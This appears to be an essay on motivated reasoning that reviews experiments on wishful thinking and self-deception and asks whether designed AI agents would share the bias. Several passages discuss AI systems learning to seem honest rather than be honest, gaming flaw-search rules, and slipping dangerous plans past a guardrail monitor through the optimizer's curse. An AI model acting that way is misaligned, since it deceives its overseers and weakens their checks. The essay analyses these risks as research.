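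A difference in accuracy doesn't show that beliefs are distorted. The footbridge agent that stopped early on good news also made lopsided errors, although its probabilities were correct. The experimenters could rule out this explanation by checking the average belief. Half of the patterns were dangerous, so an ideal Bayesian's probability of danger would average 50% however it inspected them. In the first experiment, participants also stated their confidence, under a payment rule that made honest reporting their best strategy. Their probability of danger averaged 48.6%, a slight underestimate that Engelmann and colleagues found statistically significant.

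Where people looked is unlikely to explain this bias, though it might explain the bias with images that blended a face with a scene. A striped patch tilts the same way everywhere, and 150 milliseconds leaves little time to move the eyes. But participants had unlimited time to answer, so they may have dwelt on the more comforting impression. Fear may also have biased their perception, or they may merely have preferred to say "safe", even though a wrong answer could cost them money. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

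The threat of losing money seems to matter more than the payoff. In a fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one kind of pattern appeared, while another 300 started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever one kind appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8, apart from a bonus for accuracy. The first group was biased by about 14 points toward the pattern that meant no loss. The second was biased by about 5 points in the opposite direction, toward the pattern that paid nothing.

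If the bias depended only on differences in reward, the two groups should have shown it equally, since the good and bad patterns differed by 50 pence in each. The group facing losses reported more anxiety, and the group hoping for gains reported more excitement. Engelmann and colleagues think negative emotions such as anxiety drive wishful thinking. They suggest that people hoping for gains may have been hedging, because someone who correctly answers "no gain" misses the 50 pence but may get the bonus. The small reverse bias in this group wasn't significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits this explanation.

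Anxiety seemed to have the opposite effect on the parent whose child was late, pushing the parent's beliefs toward the feared outcome. This may be because the parent can keep imagining disasters, while the participant has to choose between two answers and can find relief in one of them.

### Whether people trade accuracy for comfort

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) proposed that people hold the beliefs that strike the best balance between pleasant anticipation and the cost of bad decisions. Engelmann and colleagues adapted the idea to their first experiment. Let p be the accurate probability that the pattern is dangerous, and b the probability the person comes to believe. M is the prize for accuracy, D is the dread of someone who is certain of danger, and λ is the mental cost of self-deception. Leaving out the shock itself, which doesn't depend on b, the person's utility is

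U(b) = ½M(1 + 2pb − b²) − Db − λ(p − b)²

The first term is the expected prize, which is highest when b = p. The second is dread, and the third is the strain of believing something that one's evidence doesn't support. To find the best belief, set the derivative to zero:

M(p − b) − D + 2λ(p − b) = 0

b = p − D / (M + 2λ)

If p is 0.6, D is 0.2, M is 1 and λ is 0.5, the best belief b is 0.5. The theory predicts some wishful thinking whenever there is any dread, because a small error does almost no harm. Lowering b from 0.60 to 0.59 reduces dread by 0.002 and adds only 0.0001 in lost prizes and mental strain.

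The formula also predicts that larger prizes for accuracy will reduce the bias. If M rises from 1 to 20 in this example, the best belief is 0.59, which is nearly accurate. Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize from €1 to €20 in their first experiment, from 10 pence to £8 in the second, and from 5 pence to £10 in the third. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when the prize was large, but the bias did not shrink significantly in any experiment. With the £8 prize in the second experiment, they identified 60.3% of the dangerous patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns when they had nothing to lose. The bias therefore cost them about 87 pence of their expected prize.

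A large mental cost λ could hide the effect of the prize, since M would then be a small part of the total, but the bias should still grow in proportion to D. When the researchers raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, the bias rose by only about 2.7 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. However, people's feelings may not have grown nearly as much as the loss, since their average anxiety rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale.

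Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a certain point, but not at all beyond it. That point depends on how clear the evidence is. Kunda similarly argued in her 1990 review that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable to them. An ambiguous pattern, like a curt email, allows more than one reasonable interpretation, so motivation can influence the conclusion more.

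The fourth experiment supports this view. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, so they could count the dots. About half never did, and they were right 73% of the time. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Among those who counted sometimes, a larger prize for accuracy reduced the bias. People chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, the prize seems to have improved beliefs by getting people to collect better evidence.

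### Choosing what to believe

Another theory separates working out what is true from deciding what to believe. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people first calculate an accurate probability unconsciously, using Bayes' rule. They then choose a conscious belief by its expected value, much as Pascal recommended believing in God because the possible reward was so great. The value of accepting a belief A is

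V(A) = Σ P(H | evidence) × V(A, H)

where H runs over the possible truths and V(A, H) is the value of believing A when H is true.

Suppose the footbridge agent has read the curt reply and calculated a 0.25 probability of approval. Believing that the colleague approves is worth 10 if it is true and 4 if it isn't, because the belief is pleasant while it lasts. Believing that she disapproves is worth 5 if it is true and 3 if it isn't. Then

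V("she approves") = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

V("she disapproves") = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5

The agent would consciously believe that she approves, even though it has calculated that this is unlikely. One of Rigoli's examples involves a different kind of approval. A woman named Sally watches an interview with a respected climatologist, which makes climate change seem more likely to her. But her friends ridicule people who worry about it, and she wants them to admire her, so she ends up believing it isn't happening.

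The theory predicts that people's beliefs will be influenced by the value of holding them, not that people will generally believe in pleasant outcomes. If the colleague's approval became worth 8 more to the agent whatever it believed, both totals would rise by 2 and its choice would stay the same. But someone who thinks overlooking a flaw in the bridge would be disastrous may come to believe there is one.

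Rigoli finds support for this in an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009), in which people estimated the chance that a child in an orchard would pick a poisonous apple. They gave higher estimates when they read that the father could put up a fence after hearing their estimate than when he could do nothing. But a high estimate might persuade the father to act, so people had a reason to report a higher chance than they believed.

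The shock experiments are also hard for Rigoli's theory to explain. Participants faced the same chance of a shock whatever they believed, so Rigoli would have to count the relief of feeling safe as a benefit of the belief. A large enough prize for accuracy should then outweigh that relief, but the prizes offered didn't. However, Rigoli assumes that values level off as payoffs grow, which would weaken the effect of the largest prizes.

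If the theory is right, though, reward and prediction remain separate at the unconscious level. The unconscious probability would be the belief in the sense used here, since motivation doesn't affect it, and the conscious conclusion would be closer to a choice. An experimenter could distinguish the two by looking for signs of surprise. If Sally's unconscious estimate is accurate, a record heat wave should surprise her less than her opinions suggest.

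### Bad news that fades from memory

Even if people update correctly at first, their beliefs can change later as they forget some of the evidence. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs while the effect of negative feedback faded.

Participants, who were mainly students, solved ten puzzles from an intelligence test and estimated the probability that they ranked in the top half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they ranked above or below three randomly chosen members of the group, so two people with the same rank could get different feedback by luck. Some gave a second estimate immediately or 15 minutes later, and others after a month. The table shows how many percentage points their estimates moved in the direction of the feedback. The last column comes from a group who learned, just after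 the feedback, that in a month they would have to estimate their rank and would be paid for accuracy.

| Feedback | Within 15 minutes | After a month | After a month, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 10.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Mostly negative | 14.2 | 3.8 | 15.8 |

The first two columns of results come from 287 people and the last from 115. In another group of 52 people who received no feedback, the average estimate hardly changed over the month, so time alone doesn't seem to have made people more confident.

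To see whether memory was responsible, Zimmermann asked another group to recall the feedback after a month, for a payment of €2. About 91% of those with positive feedback recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those with negative feedback. All but one person in this group had remembered it 20 minutes after receiving it. Those who misremembered negative feedback tended to recall it as better than it was.

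When a correct answer was worth €50, 77% of people with negative feedback still recalled it, which wasn't significantly different from the 85% with positive feedback. Zimmermann concludes that people suppress unwelcome memories rather than erase them. People with negative feedback also remembered fewer parts of the session that involved the intelligence test than those with positive feedback did, but about as many of the unrelated parts. Memories bring related memories to mind, so a person who wants to avoid thinking about the feedback may have to avoid thinking about the test too.

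A simpler possibility is that people may think about good news more often because it is pleasant, and so remember it better without suppressing anything. The warning might then have worked by giving them a reason to think about the bad news too. In either case, valence would affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what people think about during the month.

The separation between reward and prediction may be weakest when people recall evidence. The participants' beliefs changed properly when the feedback arrived. But someone asked about their rank a month later may work it out again from whatever they remember, and recalling something is partly a choice. Suppose the footbridge agent hears one favorable and one unfavorable opinion from reviewers who are each right 75% of the time. The two cancel out, so its belief stays at 0.5. After a month, suppose it has a 91% chance of remembering the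 favorable opinion and a 50% chance of remembering the unfavorable one. If it treats what it remembers as everything it heard, its belief will average about 0.60.

Zimmermann ran the sessions with the warning and the €50 payment in late 2017, more than a year after the sessions he compared them with, so the groups may have differed. The result may also not extend to other kinds of feedback. Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021) gave people feedback on verbal and math tests, brought them back a week later, and concluded in *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior* that motivated reasoning didn't explain their results well. A week may be too short for the effect to appear, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

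People who know that they tend to forget bad news could correct for it, and Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 theory, which Zimmermann was testing, allows for such people. In Zimmermann's experiment, 25% of the people who received negative feedback said they couldn't recall it, compared with 4% of those who received positive feedback. If the two kinds of feedback were equally common, someone who couldn't recall their feedback should have been about 87% sure that it was negative.

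## Whether a designed agent would inherit the bias, and what reduces it

Experiments on people can't show whether a machine would be prone to wishful thinking unless we know why people are. If self-deception evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, an engineer could leave it out of an agent that is otherwise much like a human brain. If it comes from the ability to choose one's own thoughts, the engineer would have to build the agent without that ability or find ways to limit the harm self-deception does.

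### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), the best-known evolutionary account, argues that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes their own false claim avoids the mental effort of lying and the risk of giving themselves away, and is less likely to be punished if others find out the claim is false. Unwarranted confidence also has social advantages. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more skeptical. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, he thinks that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and that "self-deception" is a misleading name because no part of a person sets out to fool another part.

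Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether having someone to persuade makes people more confident. In their main experiment, 288 people in groups of four spent ten minutes on puzzles from an intelligence test. Half then learned that they could earn €15 in short face-to-face meetings by convincing other participants that they had done well. The rest didn't yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their probability of being in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made honest estimates the best strategy.

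Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The difference was barely significant, and leaving out one person in the second group who said 5% makes it non-significant. A follow-up with 400 people gave stronger evidence, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4%.

Half the participants are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. In the main experiment, people with nobody to persuade were 7.8 points too confident, and the prospect of persuading someone added 4.2. In the follow-up, the figures were 4.4 and 6.4. Much of the overconfidence therefore had a cause other than the prospect of persuading someone in the experiment, unless people bring it with them from daily life, where there is usually somebody to impress.

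The extra confidence did help the contestants. Before the meetings, each received a hint about their rank that had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and Schwardmann and van der Weele used these random errors to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Each extra point of private confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this came from the probability the contestants stated aloud, and the rest from how they came across. At that rate, the 4.2 points of extra confidence would gain a contestant about 1.3 points.

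The contestants learned about the meetings after they had finished the test, so they had no new evidence about how well they had done. The motive must have affected how they remembered or judged the test. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people became more overconfident when they expected to persuade others. When these people could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that brought more positive feedback. A desire to persuade can therefore affect beliefs through information seeking, one of the indirect routes, without any special mechanism for self-deception.

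At international debating competitions, the organizers randomly assign each debater a side to argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to defend. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides. Debaters prepare by looking for arguments for one side. If they then judge the question by the arguments they found, they commit selection neglect, and they might do so even if they never presented the case.

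People can sound overconfident without holding a false belief. Van Zant (2021) found that advisors expressed more overconfidence than people making private decisions, even after the people they advised had punished them for it. He attributes this to strategic self-promotion rather than self-deception. A motive to persuade others also can't easily explain the shock experiments described earlier, because the participants had no one to convince that a striped patch was harmless.

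### Why genes can't choose a false belief

In 2023, Byrnes thought the evolutionary account was "probably true on the margin", but he now broadly rejects it. He compares the genome to the code for training an image classifier on pictures that the programmer doesn't control. The programmer couldn't change the code to make the finished classifier confused about the shape of Toyota Camry tires in particular, because the classifier forms its concept of a tire during training, and the programmer can't know in advance which connections will encode it. Byrnes thinks a gene likewise can't specifically change the belief "I did badly on the test", because people also learn their concepts from experience.

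This is a good argument against genes for particular false beliefs, but people could evolve to deceive themselves without such genes. A general desire for admiration would be enough if people can also choose what to think about and which evidence to look for. Byrnes himself proposes a drive of this kind, Approval Reward. An engineer could leave this drive out of an agent, which would remove the motive to overrate whatever an audience admires. But rewarding the agent for convincing people would create a similar motive.

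### The cost of not choosing one's thoughts

Byrnes doesn't think that leaving out the social drives would be enough. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, he argues that if an AI can use all its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, its desires will have some influence on its beliefs. If it can't, as he says of GPT-4, he doubts that it could do innovative science as well as people do.

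He wrote this in 2023. Developers have since used reward to train models to reason at length before answering. Those models do choose what to think next, so their successes in research aren't evidence against his argument. But the argument shows only that a self-directed AI would have some bias, not how much, and a bias of one percentage point would matter far less than one of thirty.

Charlie Steiner, who commented on the essay, objected that the bias is inevitable only if the AI can't evaluate thoughts differently in different contexts. People can do this only to a limited extent, and they can't lose themselves completely in an imagined situation, perhaps because ancestors who did were more likely to be killed by predators. An AI could have a setting that changes how it evaluates thoughts, or it could run one simulation inside another.

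In the earlier example of the widget designer, the thought that the widget will fail had a valence of −3, and the effort of thinking had a valence of −1. Steiner's setting could reverse the sign of the ending while the AI looks for flaws:

planning: −3 − 1 = −4

looking for flaws: +3 − 1 = +2

The AI would then look for flaws as willingly as a hungry person looks for a way into a coconut.

Byrnes replied that he couldn't rule this out but guessed that it wouldn't work. He suspects that good thinkers plan and look for flaws at the same time, so a programmer may not be able to separate the two. The AI must also decide how much time to give each, which requires comparing their value on a single scale. He thinks learned habits could handle both problems flexibly, but fixed code probably couldn't.

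His point about time suggests how the bias could return. "Now I'll look for flaws" is itself a thought, and an AI that expects the search to end in embarrassment may give that thought a negative valence. A designer could avoid this by not leaving the decision to the AI, for example by making it spend a tenth of its time on every plan looking for flaws. The AI would then spend too long checking sound plans and not long enough checking bad ones, but it would still work reasonably well. The designer would also have to protect the rule from later training, since the AI might learn from reward to search without finding anything.

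### Making errors costly

Few people fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Byrnes points out that someone who gets this wrong soon gets wet, so experience teaches people to form such beliefs carefully. A mistaken political opinion usually does the person who holds it no direct harm, and he thinks this is why motivated reasoning is much more common in politics.

Paying people for accuracy can partly make up for the lack of consequences for being wrong. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. Without payment, people may have answered to support their party, so some of the gap was probably never a difference in belief.

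Paying someone to be accurate may come too late if they have already collected one-sided evidence. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the debaters' incentives for accuracy tenfold, and the debaters still favored the side they had argued. Larger prizes didn't reliably reduce the bias in the shock experiments either. Rewards for accuracy probably have to come repeatedly to change how an agent collects evidence.

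The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to Byrnes that developers could train an AI to do well in forecasting tournaments on a wide range of subjects. A common way to score a forecast is to charge a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

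The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by setting p equal to q.

This reward could correct the naive listener from the earlier example, who treats a flatterer as an ordinary judge. Half of the designs are good, so a listener who asks nobody can say 0.5 every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.25. After asking the flatterer, the listener says 0.8 or 0.2, and the cases are as follows.

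| Design | Flatterer's answer | Probability | Forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Praise | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Bad | Praise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Bad | Criticism | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The average penalty is 0.28, so the listener would do better to ask nobody. With a completely frank critic, the same forecasts would have a penalty of only 0.04. Rewarding accuracy would therefore teach the listener to prefer the critic, even if the listener never recognized the flattery. Curiosity couldn't have this effect once flattery had made the listener feel sure.

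The method works only for questions whose answers become known. The listener can find out whether anyone builds the bridge, but may never learn what the colleague privately thought of it. The second part of Shulman's proposal might help with the remaining questions. Developers could identify the habits of reasoning that lead to good forecasts, train classifiers to recognize them, and reward the AI for reasoning that way on those questions too.

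Byrnes thinks forecasting would be a good motive for an AI to have among others. He considers the classifiers somewhat redundant in the kind of AI he expects, because its critic would learn to recognize good reasoning anyway. But he notes that people who succeed at inventing things or founding companies can be confidently wrong about religion and politics. This suggests that good habits don't carry over easily from questions with quick answers to questions without them. An AI scored on its forecasts might also try to make the world more predictable, as the news recommender did in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues.

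### Looking for failure on purpose

An agent can also change what it thinks about. Byrnes recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong, for instance by not treating one's opinions as part of one's identity, and more attractive to look for mistakes. Someone can take pride in always asking how a plan might fail, and spend time with people who admire that. In the widget example, suppose the thought of a flaw improves from −3 to −1 and pride adds 3. Effort still subtracts 1, so each thought in the search has a valence of +1 instead of −4, and the designer keeps looking.

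He says, partly as a joke, that developers should sign an AI up for rationality classes and encourage it to read *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book about wanting to see things as they are. A very capable AI might see the value of accurate beliefs and develop habits that support them by itself. If it didn't, developers might adjust its critic so that it was excited to read the book, as people are when someone they admire recommends one.

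Using approval to encourage honesty risks teaching an agent like the one with the footbridge only to seem honest. If the colleague admires people who find their own mistakes, the agent has a reason to look for its own mistakes, but also to mention a few harmless ones in front of her. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it seems.

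There is evidence that a specific habit reduces bias in people more than a general wish to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred murder and another that found it didn't. People usually rate the study they agree with as the better one, and come away with stronger views. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The bias was much smaller when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

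We would expect this if desire affects beliefs by influencing which thoughts people have. People who want to be fair may think they already are, and wanting to be fair doesn't give them anything specific to consider next. Asking them about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to consider, which makes them apply the same standards to both studies.

Looking for alternatives can also backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported experiments on hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew all along how something would turn out. People who had to think of ten ways events could have gone differently found it hard, and ended up more certain that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that there were few alternatives.

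Fear can also drive a search for flaws. The commenter Lorxus argued that such a search works only in people who are desperate not to be wrong, because anyone calmer will give up too soon. Byrnes answered that he feels only slightly anxious about publishing something embarrassing, and that the anxiety probably improves his writing. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience.

A designer who doesn't want to find flaws can give the job to someone who does. In the earlier example, a reluctant designer had a 22% chance of finding a flaw if there was one, and a willing searcher had a 69% chance. If the willing searcher is a separate critic and finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 0.5 to

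0.31 / (0.31 + 1) ≈ 0.24

This is the belief that the reluctant designer reached by mistake, but now the evidence supports it.

The critic's wishes can also bias its reports in the other direction. Suppose a critic who is eager to find flaws reports a flaw in 30% of sound designs and 69% of flawed ones. A report should then raise the probability of a flaw from 0.50 to only 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.30) ≈ 0.70, and a designer who treats every report as proof will discard some sound designs.

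It also matters whether the critic really disagrees. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to seek information supporting the option they already favored. Including a member who preferred another option reduced this tendency more than asking someone to play devil's advocate. In a machine, a critic could have its own reward that is higher when the plan fails, but if it used the planner's world model, it would miss any flaw that the model couldn't represent.

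### Exploring at random and reweighting

Better habits of thought can't supply evidence that an agent never collected. In the hot stove example, the agent returned to a colleague only if her first reaction was +1 rather than −1, so its estimates averaged −0.25 when the true value was 0.

Suppose the agent also returns after one bad meeting in ten, chosen at random. If it takes a plain average of what it sees, its estimate improves only to −0.225. It can remove the rest of the bias by giving more weight to the meetings it was unlikely to have, a method that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. With x₁ and x₂ for the two reactions, the estimate is

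½ [ x₁ + x₂ / P(second meeting) ]

where the second term is 0 if there was no second meeting. After a good first meeting the probability is 1, so x₂ counts once. After a bad one the probability is 0.1, so x₂ counts ten times, standing in for the nine occasions when the agent stayed away. The estimate now averages exactly 0.

This weighting makes the estimates noisier. If a bad meeting is followed by a good one, the estimate is ½(−1 + 10) = 4.5, although no reaction can be better than 1. The agent would need many colleagues, or many meetings, before these errors averaged out. It could get steadier estimates by exploring more often, but it would then spend more time with people who really dislike its work. If it never returned after a bad meeting, the probability of returning would be zero and no weight could correct the estimate.

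A machine can apply these weights more easily than a person can, because its actor computes the probability of each action and the agent can store it with the data. People seldom know how likely they were to look somewhere else. But the weights correct only for the agent's own choices. If a flatterer holds back criticism, the agent can't give extra weight to criticism it never heard. Random exploration still helps if it sometimes leads the agent to ask somebody else.

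Exploration also complements costly errors, which teach an agent nothing about the plans and people it wrongly avoids.

### A predictor without goals

A more radical remedy is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals in the world. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would only explain the world and answer questions about it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

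The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, and an inference program would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) P(theory | data)

For example, one theory might be that the colleague likes the bridge and was busy when she replied, and another that she dislikes it. The system would give each theory a probability and combine their predictions, rather than commit to whichever seemed best. It would also treat a statement as evidence that somebody made it, without assuming it was true. Praise from a flatterer would then raise the probability that the bridge is good only as much as the flatterer's habits justified.

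Such a system would get no reward for believing that the colleague approves, so it would have no motive for wishful thinking. But Byrnes's dilemma still applies. There are far too many possible theories and experiments to try them all, so something has to choose which ones to pursue. If the system can't choose well, Byrnes would expect it to be a poor scientist. If it can, it is directing its own thinking and has a goal.

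A system could choose experiments by how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty without biasing its beliefs toward good news. Swapping the labels "approves" and "disapproves" doesn't change the expected reduction, so the rule can't favor an experiment because it is likely to bring good news. The system could still remain ignorant about subjects it found unpromising, or become overconfident if its search for theories missed a good one, but those errors wouldn't systematically favor what anyone wanted to be true.

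Users' wishes are harder to keep out, because users choose the questions. A designer who asks only why the colleague might like the bridge will get accurate answers to one-sided questions. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the risk of another AI's plans and block the dangerous ones. The other AI does have goals, and it decides which plans to submit. If it submits a thousand equally dangerous plans, the optimizer's curse applies to the guardrail's errors. The plan with the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to get through, and that estimate will be too low by about 3.2 times the typical error.
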